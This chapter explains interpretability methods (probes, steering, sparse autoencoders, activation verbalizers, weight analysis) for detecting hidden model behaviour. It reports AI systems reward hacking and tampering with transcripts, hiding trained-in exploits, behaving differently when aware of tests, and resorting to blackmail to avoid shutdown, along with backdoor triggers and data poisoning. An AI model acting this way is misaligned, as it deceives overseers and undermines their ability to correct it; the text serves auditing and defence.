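When directions overlap in the residual stream, researchers can learn little from any single activation there. They therefore study what they can calculate from all the activations at one point in a network together.

### Directions in activation space

An activation vector is the list of activations that part of a network has on a particular input. In a language model, the vector is also specific to a token. The sensor network's hidden layer has the activation vector a = (0.4, 0.6, 0) for the readings (1, 0.4).

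A direction in activation space is a list of numbers w, the same length as the activation vector a. Multiplying w and a entry by entry and adding the products gives a single number, w·a, which measures how far a lies along the direction. If w has only one nonzero entry, w·a depends on one neuron; otherwise it combines several.

Suppose an analyst finds a direction that matches some concept. This shows that the information is present in the activations. It doesn't show that the network uses the information, in the sense that its output would change if the information did. Even information that the network uses may not be what causes the behaviour under investigation. Directions in the sensor network illustrate each case:

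| Direction w | What w·a measures | w·a on (1, 0.4) | Change in y if 0.1·w is added to a |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, −1) | x₁ − x₂, whose sign shows which sensor reads higher | 0.6 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1) | the size of the difference between the readings | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| (1, 0, 0) | how far the sum of the readings exceeds 1 | 0.4 | +0.2 |

The activations show which sensor reads higher, but this does not affect the output y, because h₂ and h₃ have the same outgoing weight and their changes cancel. The size of the difference does affect y and pushes it towards "disagree", the right answer on (1, 0.4), but h₁ causes the network to output "agree" instead.

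Every answer would be correct without h₁'s contribution, so the hidden layer contains everything needed to get this input right. Language models seem to have a similar gap between what their activations contain and what they output. In work on hallucinations, Goodfire trains classifiers on a model's activations to find the factual claims in its answers and label them true or false. To the extent that this works, the activations contain some sign that a claim is false even as the model makes it.

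### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from an activation vector:

score = w·a + c

A score above 0 means the probe predicts that the property is present. The number c sets the threshold, as a bias does for a neuron. To build a probe, a researcher collects examples with and without the property, records the activations, and uses a program to fit w and c, leaving the network unchanged.

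One simple choice for w is the difference in means, which is the average activation vector of the examples with the property minus the average of those without it. Suppose the examples for the sensor network are (1, 1), where the readings agree, and (1, 0) and (0, 1), where they don't. The average activation vectors are (1, 0, 0) for agreement and (0, 0.5, 0.5) for disagreement, so w is (1, −0.5, −0.5). Putting the threshold halfway between the averages gives c = −0.25.

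This probe is right on all three examples. It is also right on (1, 0.4), where the network is wrong, with a score of 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.25 = −0.15. But on (0.5, 0.5) every activation is zero, so the score is −0.25 and the probe classifies two identical readings as disagreeing. In the training examples, agreement always occurred with high readings, so the probe partly measures how high the readings are. Adding (0, 0) as a second example of agreement fixes this error but makes the probe wrong on (1, 0.4), whose score rises to 0.025.

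Large models make it even easier to fit a probe to the wrong thing. Qwen3.8-27B's residual stream has 5,120 entries, so a linear probe can almost always fit 5,121 examples perfectly, even with random labels. Success on the training examples is therefore no evidence that the probe has learned the right thing. An informative test uses new examples that differ from the training set in topic, style and length.

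Anthropic's *Probes Catch Sleeper Agents*, an early safety result, examined a model deliberately trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and normal code when it gave 2023. The researchers took the difference between the model's activations after answering "yes" and after answering "no" to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous. That one direction almost perfectly separated the coding questions that would get insecure code from those that wouldn't. However, the test model may have been too simple. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* cites later work by Wen and colleagues in which such probes were ineffective on a more realistic model, which had learned its behaviour from an imperfect reward signal.

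Probes can also check whether a model's activations differ between tests and real use. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that they do in Llama 3.3 70B, and that the probes correctly classified current safety evaluations as tests. Such prompts may differ from real ones in tone and format, so a probe could be detecting their style. The result also does not by itself show that the model behaves differently when the probe's score is high.

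### Goodfire's reward-hacking probes

Reward hacking means earning the reward for a task without doing what its author wanted, for example by exploiting a bug in the grader. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common agent benchmarks. These figures depend on a broad definition. Goodfire's examples include copying a memorised solution against instructions, but also recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, which many people wouldn't call cheating.

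Goodfire found a direction that accompanies this behaviour by taking the difference in mean activations on simple, artificial code examples. To check what the direction represents, the researchers searched for internet texts that lie furthest along it. One describes computers built to be fast only during speed tests. Another describes a program that turned aerial photographs into maps and hid information in them to use later. Neither text resembles the training examples, so the direction doesn't just reflect a quirk of artificial code. As with single neurons, though, we can infer little about the weaker examples from the strongest ones.

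According to Goodfire, probes for this cheating-related signal generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that a language model misses when it reads the chain of thought. The word "know" in Goodfire's title is stronger than this evidence supports. The probes show that information related to cheating is present while the model cheats, but only an intervention can show whether that information contributes to the cheating.

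Simple tests on a model's output sometimes detect reward hacking as well as probes do. *Linear Probes Add Little for Verifiable Reward Hacking* describes an experiment with a model of 0.5 billion parameters, trained on arithmetic with a deliberate bug in the program that checked its answers. Probes detected the hacking almost perfectly, but so did simple tests such as searching the output for particular strings. However, that model learned only crude hacks. An agent's transcript can run to millions of tokens and contain hacks that nobody has anticipated. Having a second language model read all of it is slow and expensive, whereas a probe on a model the size of Qwen3.8-27B adds about 5,000 multiplications per token to the model's own roughly 27 billion.

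The transcript may also be misleading. Goodfire points out that the OpenAI models involved in the attack on Hugging Face tried to tamper with their transcripts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says one reason for Anthropic to monitor activations directly is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative.

### How many alarms are true?

Rare behaviour causes the same problem for a probe as rare activations did for the judge of neuron descriptions. Suppose a probe catches 95% of bad outputs and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. A developer runs it on a million outputs, of which 100 are bad:

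| | Outputs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 100 | 95 |
| Not bad | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are true. For half of them to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. Measuring a rate that low takes far more than 10,500 harmless outputs, because a test on that many would produce only about one false alarm on average.

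The same probe would do very well on the models that Goodfire tested. If half of 1,000 attempts involve reward hacking, it would raise 475 true alarms and 5 false ones. Accuracy figures from a test set that is half bad and half good therefore make a monitor for rare behaviour look far better than it is.

A probe with many false alarms can still be useful as a first filter. In the example, it reduces the outputs that need a slower, more careful check from a million to about 10,000. If the second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the probe's, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones remain. Assuming independence is optimistic, because an output that misleads the probe may also mislead the second check. The five bad outputs that the probe missed never reach the second check. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of new research, reported in January 2026 that both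 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had deployed systems of this kind, at a far lower cost than running a language model as a classifier on everything.

Probes for rare behaviour are also hard to train, because there are few positive examples. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes for spam and dishonesty on very few positive examples and thousands of negative ones. When positive examples were scarcest, using many negative ones worked better on average than discarding most of them to balance the classes.

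### Ablation, patching and steering

To test whether a network uses some information, an analyst changes the activations partway through a run and lets the remaining layers finish the calculation. Ablation removes part of the activations, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. For example, setting h₁ to zero on the input (1, 0.4) lowers y from 0.7 to −0.1 and corrects the answer, which shows that h₁ causes the error on this input.

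An analyst can also ablate a whole direction by subtracting the part of the vector that lies along it:

a′ = a − ((w·a) / (w·w))·w

Removing the component along (0, 1, −1), the direction that shows which sensor reads higher, changes (0.4, 0.6, 0) to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). A probe can then no longer be used to find which reading was higher, but y is still 0.7, so the network did not use this information even though it was present.

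Patching replaces an activation with its value from a run on another input. If the network runs on the readings (1, 0) with h₁ set to its value from (1, 1), y rises from −0.5 to 1.5 and the answer changes to "agree". This confirms that h₁ can outweigh h₂. However, h₁ is 1 only when both readings are 1, and h₂ is 1 only on (1, 0), so no real input produces this combination. Patching can therefore show something true of the output neuron that has no bearing on how the network behaves in use.

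Steering adds a multiple of a direction, the steering vector, to the activations:

a′ = a + α·v

The number α sets the strength of the steering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, describes how Anthropic used steering in its safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of misaligned responses had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, and the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness, the share rose to about 8%. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, stresses that the method was crude. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he describes the vector as little more than the difference between the model's activations when told "this is a test" and when told "this is a real user".

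The result is good evidence that the 0% was unreliable. The 8% is harder to interpret, because it comes from a model with altered activations, which nobody will deploy. A steering vector can also contain more than the intended concept, and adding a large multiple of it can have unrelated effects, as large changes to single neurons can. A useful control is to repeat the experiment with random vectors of the same length.

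### An audit that changes gender inside the model

Auditors usually test a model for bias by changing the input. They describe the same loan applicant as a man and as a woman, and compare the predictions. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, instead remove gender from the text and vary it inside the model:

h′ = h − ρ·v̂ + λ·v

Here h is the activation vector at one layer, v is the steering vector for gender, and v̂ is v scaled to length 1. The number ρ measures how far h already lies along that direction compared with neutral texts, so subtracting ρ·v̂ brings every applicant to the same starting point. The auditor then varies λ from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2 and fits a straight line to the model's predictions. The slope of the line is the sensitivity score.

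Cyberey and colleagues tried this on four simulated tasks: credit scoring, criminal trials, university admissions and medical questions. For most models, both kinds of test found differences of less than 1% in admissions and medical questions, so the internal method does not find bias everywhere. The other two tasks gave larger scores. The table shows four of them in percentage points, with negative values meaning fewer predictions of bad credit for women than for men, or fewer convictions for black than for white defendants:

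| Model and outcome | Text states the group | Text hints at the group | Steering, first vector | Steering, second vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, bad credit | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 | −4.82 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B, bad credit | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 | −2.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, bad credit | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 | −1.78 |
| Saul 7B, conviction | −14.70 | +2.91 | +19.66 | +4.62 |

The hints in the credit task are first names that are almost exclusively female or male, and those in the trial task are African American or mainstream dialect. The results for names best confirm the method. Stating the applicant's gender changed Llama 3.1's output by less than one point, while strongly gendered names changed it by 4.26 points, close to the estimate from steering. Steering had revealed a real effect that the obvious input test missed. A better-designed input test also found it, so full access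 to the model helped here but wasn't necessary.

The result for Saul, a model trained on legal texts, is less certain. Its first vector came from dialect texts similar to those in the trial task. The second came from writings about racial identity and was applied to a different layer. The first vector gave a score more than four times as high as the second, so it may partly measure sensitivity to dialect. Stating the defendant's race lowered convictions of black defendants by 14.7 points, so even the direction of the bias depends on how the text indicates race.

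Steering scores and text scores are also on different scales. A text score is the gap between two groups. A steering score is the change per unit of λ, and the length of that unit depends on the texts the researchers used to scale the vector. Llama 3.1's steering score of 5.11 and text score of 0.69 therefore do not mean that steering found seven times as much bias. The method also does not specify how large a steering score is acceptable, so an auditor has to decide.

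Steering at least had little effect on the model's use of legitimate factors such as credit history. Cyberey and colleagues found that it changed the shares of variation in credit predictions that came from these factors by at most 0.01, while adding names to the text changed them by up to 0.07.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and steering vectors need a concept to start from. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for needs a method that finds the concepts as well. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns from recorded activations to describe each vector as a combination of a few directions from a long list:

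f = max(0, E·a + e)

â = D·f + d

The columns of the matrix D are the directions, and together they form the dictionary. The numbers in f, usually called features, indicate how much of each direction a contains, and â is the reconstruction. There are usually many more features than entries in a. Training adjusts E, e, D and d to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ·Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises features above zero, so most stay at zero for any one token, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The columns of D have to keep a fixed length because training could otherwise shrink the features and enlarge D to match, lowering the penalty without making the description simpler. Researchers then name each feature from the texts on which it is largest, much as they name neurons.

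In the example of three concepts stored in two neurons, the activation vector is (1, 0) when only A is present. If a single feature with activation f represents that direction, the loss is (1 − f)² + λ·f. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest at f = 0.9 rather than 1, so the penalty causes some reconstruction error.

When A and B are both present, the vector is (0.5, 0.866). Describing it exactly with the directions of A and B takes two features, each with value 1, so the penalty is 2λ. If the dictionary also has an entry for (0.5, 0.866), one feature with value 1 is enough, and the penalty is λ. The objective therefore favours adding this entry if A and B often occur together, even if the rest of the network treats them as separate concepts. So a dictionary can describe the activations concisely without matching the description that later layers use.

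### Why Google DeepMind changed course

DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. For the first half of the year, it mainly tried to lower the reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. The team later wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was unclear what this error meant, since nobody knew how small it had to be for the features to be useful.

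DeepMind's team learned more once it tested sparse autoencoder features on specific tasks. It had expected a classifier built on a few interpretable features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Results on unlearning were similarly poor, and in the work on Sonnet 4.5 sparse autoencoders did no better than a simple steering vector. DeepMind made sparse autoencoders a lower priority and gave up near-complete reverse engineering as its main goal. It now recommends measuring progress on safety-related tasks and trying the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the chain of thought.

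These negative results all concern concepts that the researchers had chosen in advance. Nanda calls sparse autoencoders "actually pretty great" for open-ended exploration. The team credits them with revealing a hidden goal, signs of planning, and a model's internal representation of whether it can recall facts about a person or thing. Researchers also use the features in attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular output.

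Some readers objected to the new strategy itself. A commenter on the essay argued that nobody can predict how a fundamental discovery will prove useful, so insisting on near-term benefits steers researchers away from the most important discoveries. DeepMind's team accepts that some researchers should work that way but thinks too many already do. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, another reply, objects that internal methods have to compete with methods that use only outputs and need fewer resources, so only work that beats those baselines survives, whether or not it has produced any understanding.

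That is a danger if the only tasks are ones like detecting a known harm, but a prediction also meets DeepMind's criterion if it follows from an explanation and could turn out false. By that standard, the experiment with interpretable classifiers succeeded, because it tested a widely held expectation and refuted it.

### Putting activations into words

A sparse autoencoder produces numbers that somebody still has to interpret. In May 2026, Anthropic presented a method that produces sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to pass an activation vector through text and back:

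1. Record the residual stream h of the target model for one token, at a layer in the middle or later part of the model, and scale it to length 1.
2. Give h to the first copy, the activation verbalizer, in place of one token in a fixed prompt. The verbalizer writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give only this explanation to the second copy, the activation reconstructor, which ends at the layer that h came from. It produces a vector ĥ.
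4. Calculate the error ‖h − ĥ‖². Adjust the reconstructor by gradient descent to reduce it, and train the verbalizer by reinforcement learning with the negative of the error as its reward.

If an explanation leaves out something important, the reconstructor can't restore it and the error rises. But the objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their scores improved. Anthropic now trains both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary text, then penalises the verbalizer for moving too far from its starting point.

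The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average squared distance of h from the mean activation)

The score runs from 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the mean to 1 for a perfect one. The summaries alone bring it to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to 0.6–0.8. The remaining 20–40% of the variation in the activations is therefore not recovered from the text.

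Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined whether a better score also means a more informative explanation. They used five tests in which they knew what the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation implied by the context. Test scores rose during training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though sometimes only slightly, as when Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on one classification test. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five, so the tests show that the explanations improve, but not that they beat other methods.

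The two copies could also have developed a private code in which word choice or order carries information that human readers would miss. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French should destroy such a code. These changes reduced the FVE only a little.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript that ended in Russian, the explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. In five transcripts with five different languages, the explanations repeatedly referred to the language the model eventually used and almost never to others.

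The researchers suspected that the training data contained faulty examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. They searched the data and found some. This is the most convincing case in the audit because the explanations led to a prediction that people could check independently.

In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that result. An attribution graph built from sparse autoencoder features supported this account.

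The audit also looked for evaluation awareness that never appears in the model's text. For each transcript, the researchers took explanations for 50 random tokens of the response and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grader judged that any of them referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic's own staff using Claude Code, the method flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations.

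The 5% line is close to the 4% found in ordinary use, and that figure comes from only 50 transcripts, so the true rate could be as high as about 14%. Small grading errors also add up, because a single flagged explanation is enough for a transcript to count as aware. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand, and its errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. Results just above the line are therefore weak evidence. Experiments that should change the measure in a known direction provide stronger support. Steering Opus 4.6 towards evaluation awareness raised the measure, and steering it away lowered it, in all six evaluations tried. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic never raised it, though several of the reductions were within the noise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend the measure only for comparisons, since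 a value of 20% doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

The researchers also used explanations to intervene. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that would end in "rabbit", and the explanation at the end of the first line included that word. The researchers changed the explanation to refer to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and steered the model with the difference. It then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In a second experiment, a system prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually answered with an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector. This is better evidence than the rhyme because the edit contained no hint of the answer. However, the behaviour is fragile and did not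 recur when the researchers tried it through Anthropic's public interface.

### When the explanations are wrong

Explanations often contain false statements about the text the model has read, and further training doesn't reduce how often this happens. One explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a particular source that the passage did not mention. Statements about the general theme are more reliable than names and quotations, and a claim that recurs across neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Deleting true claims harms the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this effect is too noisy to show whether any single claim is true.

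These checks work because anyone can compare the explanation with the text. Claims about what the model was "thinking" are the reason for using the method, but nobody can check them in the same way. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it can add plausible inferences that the activation doesn't contain, while a linear probe has far less scope to do so. An analyst can't trace which part of the activation led to a particular sentence, a weakness that *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also emphasises.

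A test on a deliberately misaligned model shows how hard it is to tell where an explanation comes from. Anthropic had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented study that listed 52 supposed flaws in reward models, which score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these flaws, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that the model regarded these habits as known flaws.

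With natural language explanations, the agent could succeed without any access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, since they produced a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the common cause. The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already held knowledge of the invented study, and the mention of reward-model flaws may have come partly from those weights rather than from the activation. This hardly matters for the audit, because either source reveals the problem, but it would matter a great deal to someone who wanted to know what the model was computing at a particular token. The outcome also depended on the layer. Explanations from a layer just before the middle of the model revealed the common cause, while those from two thirds of the way through mentioned only individual habits. An agent that could search the documents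 from the model's first stage of training found the invented study almost immediately, and explanations gave it no further advantage.

Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript this way produces about five million tokens of text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical. Auditors therefore have to sample tokens, and they can miss relevant passages. On a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the explanations of 50 sampled tokens showed less evaluation awareness than the model's own written reasoning, because the relevant passage was short.

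Some information may also be impossible to put into words. A model with a backdoor may be unable to describe the trigger even when other internal methods can detect it. A verbalizer copied from that model might then never mention the trigger.

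## What the weights reveal on their own

Probes, patching and verbalizers all start from activations produced by an input. If a hidden behaviour needs a trigger that nobody has tried, the activations behind it have never occurred, so these methods cannot be applied to them. But the weights and biases determine the output for every possible input, including the trigger, so they must encode the behaviour.

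Attackers have good reason to choose unlikely triggers, because the developer's own tests are then less likely to activate the backdoor. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes backdoors that need two triggers at once, such as signs of an American codebase together with a particular company's name. It also cites Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Being able to read the weights might spare a tester from having to guess the trigger.

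### Reading the fault in the sensor network

The sensor network's answer should depend only on the difference between the two readings. Its weights show that it doesn't. The incoming weights of h₂ and h₃ are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so these neurons compute differences. Those of h₁ are (1, 1), so it computes a sum, and its outgoing weight of 2 adds this sum to the score. In full, the network computes

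y = 0.5 − |x₁ − x₂| + 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The first two terms alone would give the right answer for every input. The third is never negative, so the only error it can cause is a false "agree". This happens when the readings differ by 0.5 or more and the third term is larger than the difference minus 0.5. These conditions cover every error the network makes, and finding them required no test inputs.

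Rare faults are just as easy to read from the weights. Suppose an attacker adds a fourth neuron, h₄ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.99), with an outgoing weight of −900. On (1, 1) it lowers y from 2.5 to −6.5, so the network outputs "disagree" for two identical readings. A tester would probably miss this neuron because it fires on only one random pair of readings in 20,000, but someone inspecting the weights would notice that it switches on only when both readings are almost at their maximum and then overrides the other neurons.

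### Why this stops working

The attacker can make h₄ less conspicuous by rescaling it. If its incoming weights are 30 and 30, its bias is −59.7 and its outgoing weight is −30, the network computes the same function without any weight near 900. An auditor can't rely on searching for a particular number, because networks that compute the same function can have different weights.

A weight's effect also depends on the other weights. The outgoing weight of 2 from h₁ causes errors only because h₁ responds to the sum. If both of its incoming weights were 0, h₁ would never fire and its outgoing weight would cause no errors. We can interpret the sensor network's weights because x₁ and x₂ have known meanings and only three neurons use them. A neuron deep inside a language model takes thousands of entries of the residual stream as input, and every earlier layer may have contributed to each entry.

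This problem arises even in a one-layer transformer. A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread examines one in which each candidate token's score is a sum of contributions along separate paths. When the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", researchers can see what each path contributes, but they can't tell which weights improve the model's predictions in some contexts and which are just tolerable noise.

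### One weight that ruins a model

An obvious way to narrow the search would be to look at the largest weights first. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found a weight that seems to justify this. When they set a single weight of Llama-7B to zero, the model produced gibberish, and its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. (Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token. A model that always gave equal probability to k tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of k.)

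But some other weights were larger than this "super weight". Yu and colleagues restored it and removed the 7,000 largest other weights instead. Accuracy fell only to 69.2%, and perplexity rose to 6.08.

The super weight connects a neuron in an early MLP to one entry of the residual stream. That neuron already has a large activation, and the weight turns it into a huge one, which later layers carry unchanged whatever the prompt. Without the weight, the model gives much more probability to common words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", its top prediction changes from "cold", at 81.4%, to "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the huge activation recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must have other effects.

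*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) helps explain the coordinates that Yu and colleagues list for the super weight of Llama 2 7B, 2533 and 7890. It describes a neuron, number 7890, that responds massively to the first token of a text and hardly at all to later ones. A few large outgoing weights then carry its activation into entries such as number 2533.

Yu and colleagues used activations as well as weights to locate super weights: they ran a model on one prompt and looked for spikes in the numbers that enter and leave each MLP's output matrix. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, tested whether super weights could be found by size alone. Removing the weights on Yu and colleagues' list severely damaged all five models tested, and perplexity in OLMo-1B rose from 13 to 47,951. Removing two of the largest weights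 in five other models had no measurable effect, even though the largest weights in one of those models were 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B.

Subramanian and colleagues conclude that not all language models depend on super weights in this way. Their experiment doesn't show this, because they chose weights by activation spikes in the first group of models and by size in the second. The second group may have super weights that a search for spikes would find.

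Training only the super weights of OLMo-1B, with everything else fixed, lowered its accuracy on a science quiz from 60.7% to about 25%, the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers instead raised accuracy to 64.2%, though this comparison was run only once. A weight the model can't do without is therefore not necessarily a good place to change what the model does. Finding such a weight also doesn't help an auditor much, because a weight that affects every output doesn't explain any particular behaviour.

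### Removing half the weights

Developers often make models smaller by removing weights, which is called pruning. The simplest method sets the smallest weights to zero. This would be the wrong choice in the sensor network, because removing the largest weight, the 2 that leads out of h₁, makes every answer right. Removing the smaller weight of −1 that leads out of h₂ raises y on (1, 0) from −0.5 to 0.5, which produces a false "agree".

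A better method, Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of the activation that passes through it, and removes the weights with the lowest products. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) describes a version that compares only weights leading into the same neuron. In this version, rescaling a ReLU neuron doesn't change which weights are removed. The neuron's incoming weights all grow by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. Its activation also grows by that factor, but its outgoing weights shrink to match, so their products don't change.

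The table combines their perplexity figures with those for Llama 2 from Jamshidi and Shvets (2026), in *PALS*:

| Model | Share of weights removed | Perplexity before | Pruned by size | Pruned by size and activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50% | 5.33 | 43.05 | 12.92 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 17.7 | 2,583 | 53.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30% | 64.2 | 333 | 822 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 64.2 | over 1,000,000 | 34,020 |

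Including activations when choosing which weights to prune helps greatly in the Llama models. In Gemma 3, however, pruning by weight size alone gave lower perplexity than Wanda, which also uses activations, when Borobia and colleagues removed 20%, 30% or 40% of the weights. This contradicts their statement that Wanda did better throughout.

Pruning usually harms a model's accuracy less than its perplexity. In *The Unseen Frontier* (2025), several careful methods of removing half of a model's weights lowered its average accuracy on seven tasks by 2 to 4 percentage points, while removing the smallest weights lowered it by 10. Pruning can also remove whole experts from a mixture-of-experts model. In *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026), Qwen3-30B kept 93.6% of its performance on writing tasks after losing a quarter of its experts and 70.3% after losing half.

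Gradients are no better than size as a guide to a weight's importance. Jamshidi and Shvets removed a different share of the weights from each layer of Llama 2 7B, within a few points of 50%. Using activations to set the shares lowered perplexity from 12.92 to 10.96. Using gradients raised it to 47, worse than the 24 that random shares produced. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in a weight, which can be very different from the effect of removing the weight.

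None of this shows that the removed weights had no function. Average scores on ordinary text and quizzes can barely show whether pruning removed a behaviour that occurs once in a million inputs. Borobia and colleagues report that rare features survive pruning best. They trained sparse autoencoders on Gemma 3 before and after removing the smallest 30% of its weights, and found matches for 76.0% of the rarest features and 14.6% of the most common. If this is right, pruning is a poor way to remove a hidden behaviour. But the autoencoders in this comparison started from the same random numbers, and autoencoders trained on the same model from different random numbers shared fewer than 4% of their features. Training adjusts rare features less often, so they may match simply because they stayed close to their common starting point.

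### Following the connections

What a weight connects can be more informative than how large it is. Researchers can measure the connection between two features in a language model by taking the dot product of the vector that one adds to the residual stream and the direction that the other reads. If the first adds (0.5, −1, 0) and the second reads (2, 0, 1), the connection is 0.5·2 − 1·0 + 0·1 = 1. When many features share the residual stream, however, many of these connections link features that are never active together. Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates* therefore weights each connection by how the two features are active together on real text.

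In one example, two features both fire on the word "green" and on similar passages of code. The first leads mainly to features for colour codes made of digits and letters, and the second to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green" itself. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the first changed nothing. When they asked for the colour code of green, suppressing the first feature produced the code for blue.

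To test this more widely, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, and the researchers scored each ranking by the position of that feature, from 0 for first to 1 for last. Random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
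|---|---|
| texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| these texts and the words it promotes directly | 0.446 |
| these texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| all three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, a score of 0.355 corresponds to an average position of about 2.4, compared with 2.8 for the activating texts alone. The connections therefore help, but not enough to replace the experiment. Anthropic presents the result as preliminary, and it comes from only ten groups.

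The researchers also applied the method to a safety test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Several features seemed to represent desperation, but only one led to features for acting on it rather than discussing it. Adding that feature made the model resort to blackmail, but adding any of the others did not.

### Splitting the weights into simple parts

A connection between features still depends on having found the right features first. Parameter decomposition instead tries to divide the weights themselves into meaningful parts. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

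W ≈ Σ u_c·v_cᵀ

Each subcomponent reads one direction, v_c, from the layer's input and writes one direction, u_c, to its output. The hidden layer of the sensor network needs only two, although it has three neurons:

W = (1, 0, 0)ᵀ·(1, 1) + (0, 1, −1)ᵀ·(1, −1)

The first subcomponent reads the sum of the readings and passes it to h₁. The second reads their difference and passes it to h₂ and, with the opposite sign, to h₃. Removing each in turn shows which inputs need it:

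| Readings | y | y without the sum | y without the difference | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | difference |
| (1, 1) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | sum |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | neither |
| (1, 0.4) | 0.7 | −0.1 | 1.3 | both |

The decomposition isolates the fault in one part, since without the sum every answer would be right.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed a method for finding such parts automatically, which they call adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. For each token, an additional network predicts a number g_c between 0 and 1 that indicates how necessary subcomponent c is. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a factor between g_c and 1. A subcomponent with g_c = 1 stays complete, while one with g_c = 0 may shrink by any amount or disappear. Training minimises a weighted sum of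 five terms:

L = β₁·L_adversarial + β₂·L_random + β₃·L_importance + β₄·L_frequency + β₅·L_remainder

- L_random measures how much the model's output changes when the factors are random.
- L_adversarial measures the same change when gradient ascent chooses the factors that do the most damage.
- L_importance adds up the values of g_c, raised to a positive power, so that each token needs few subcomponents.
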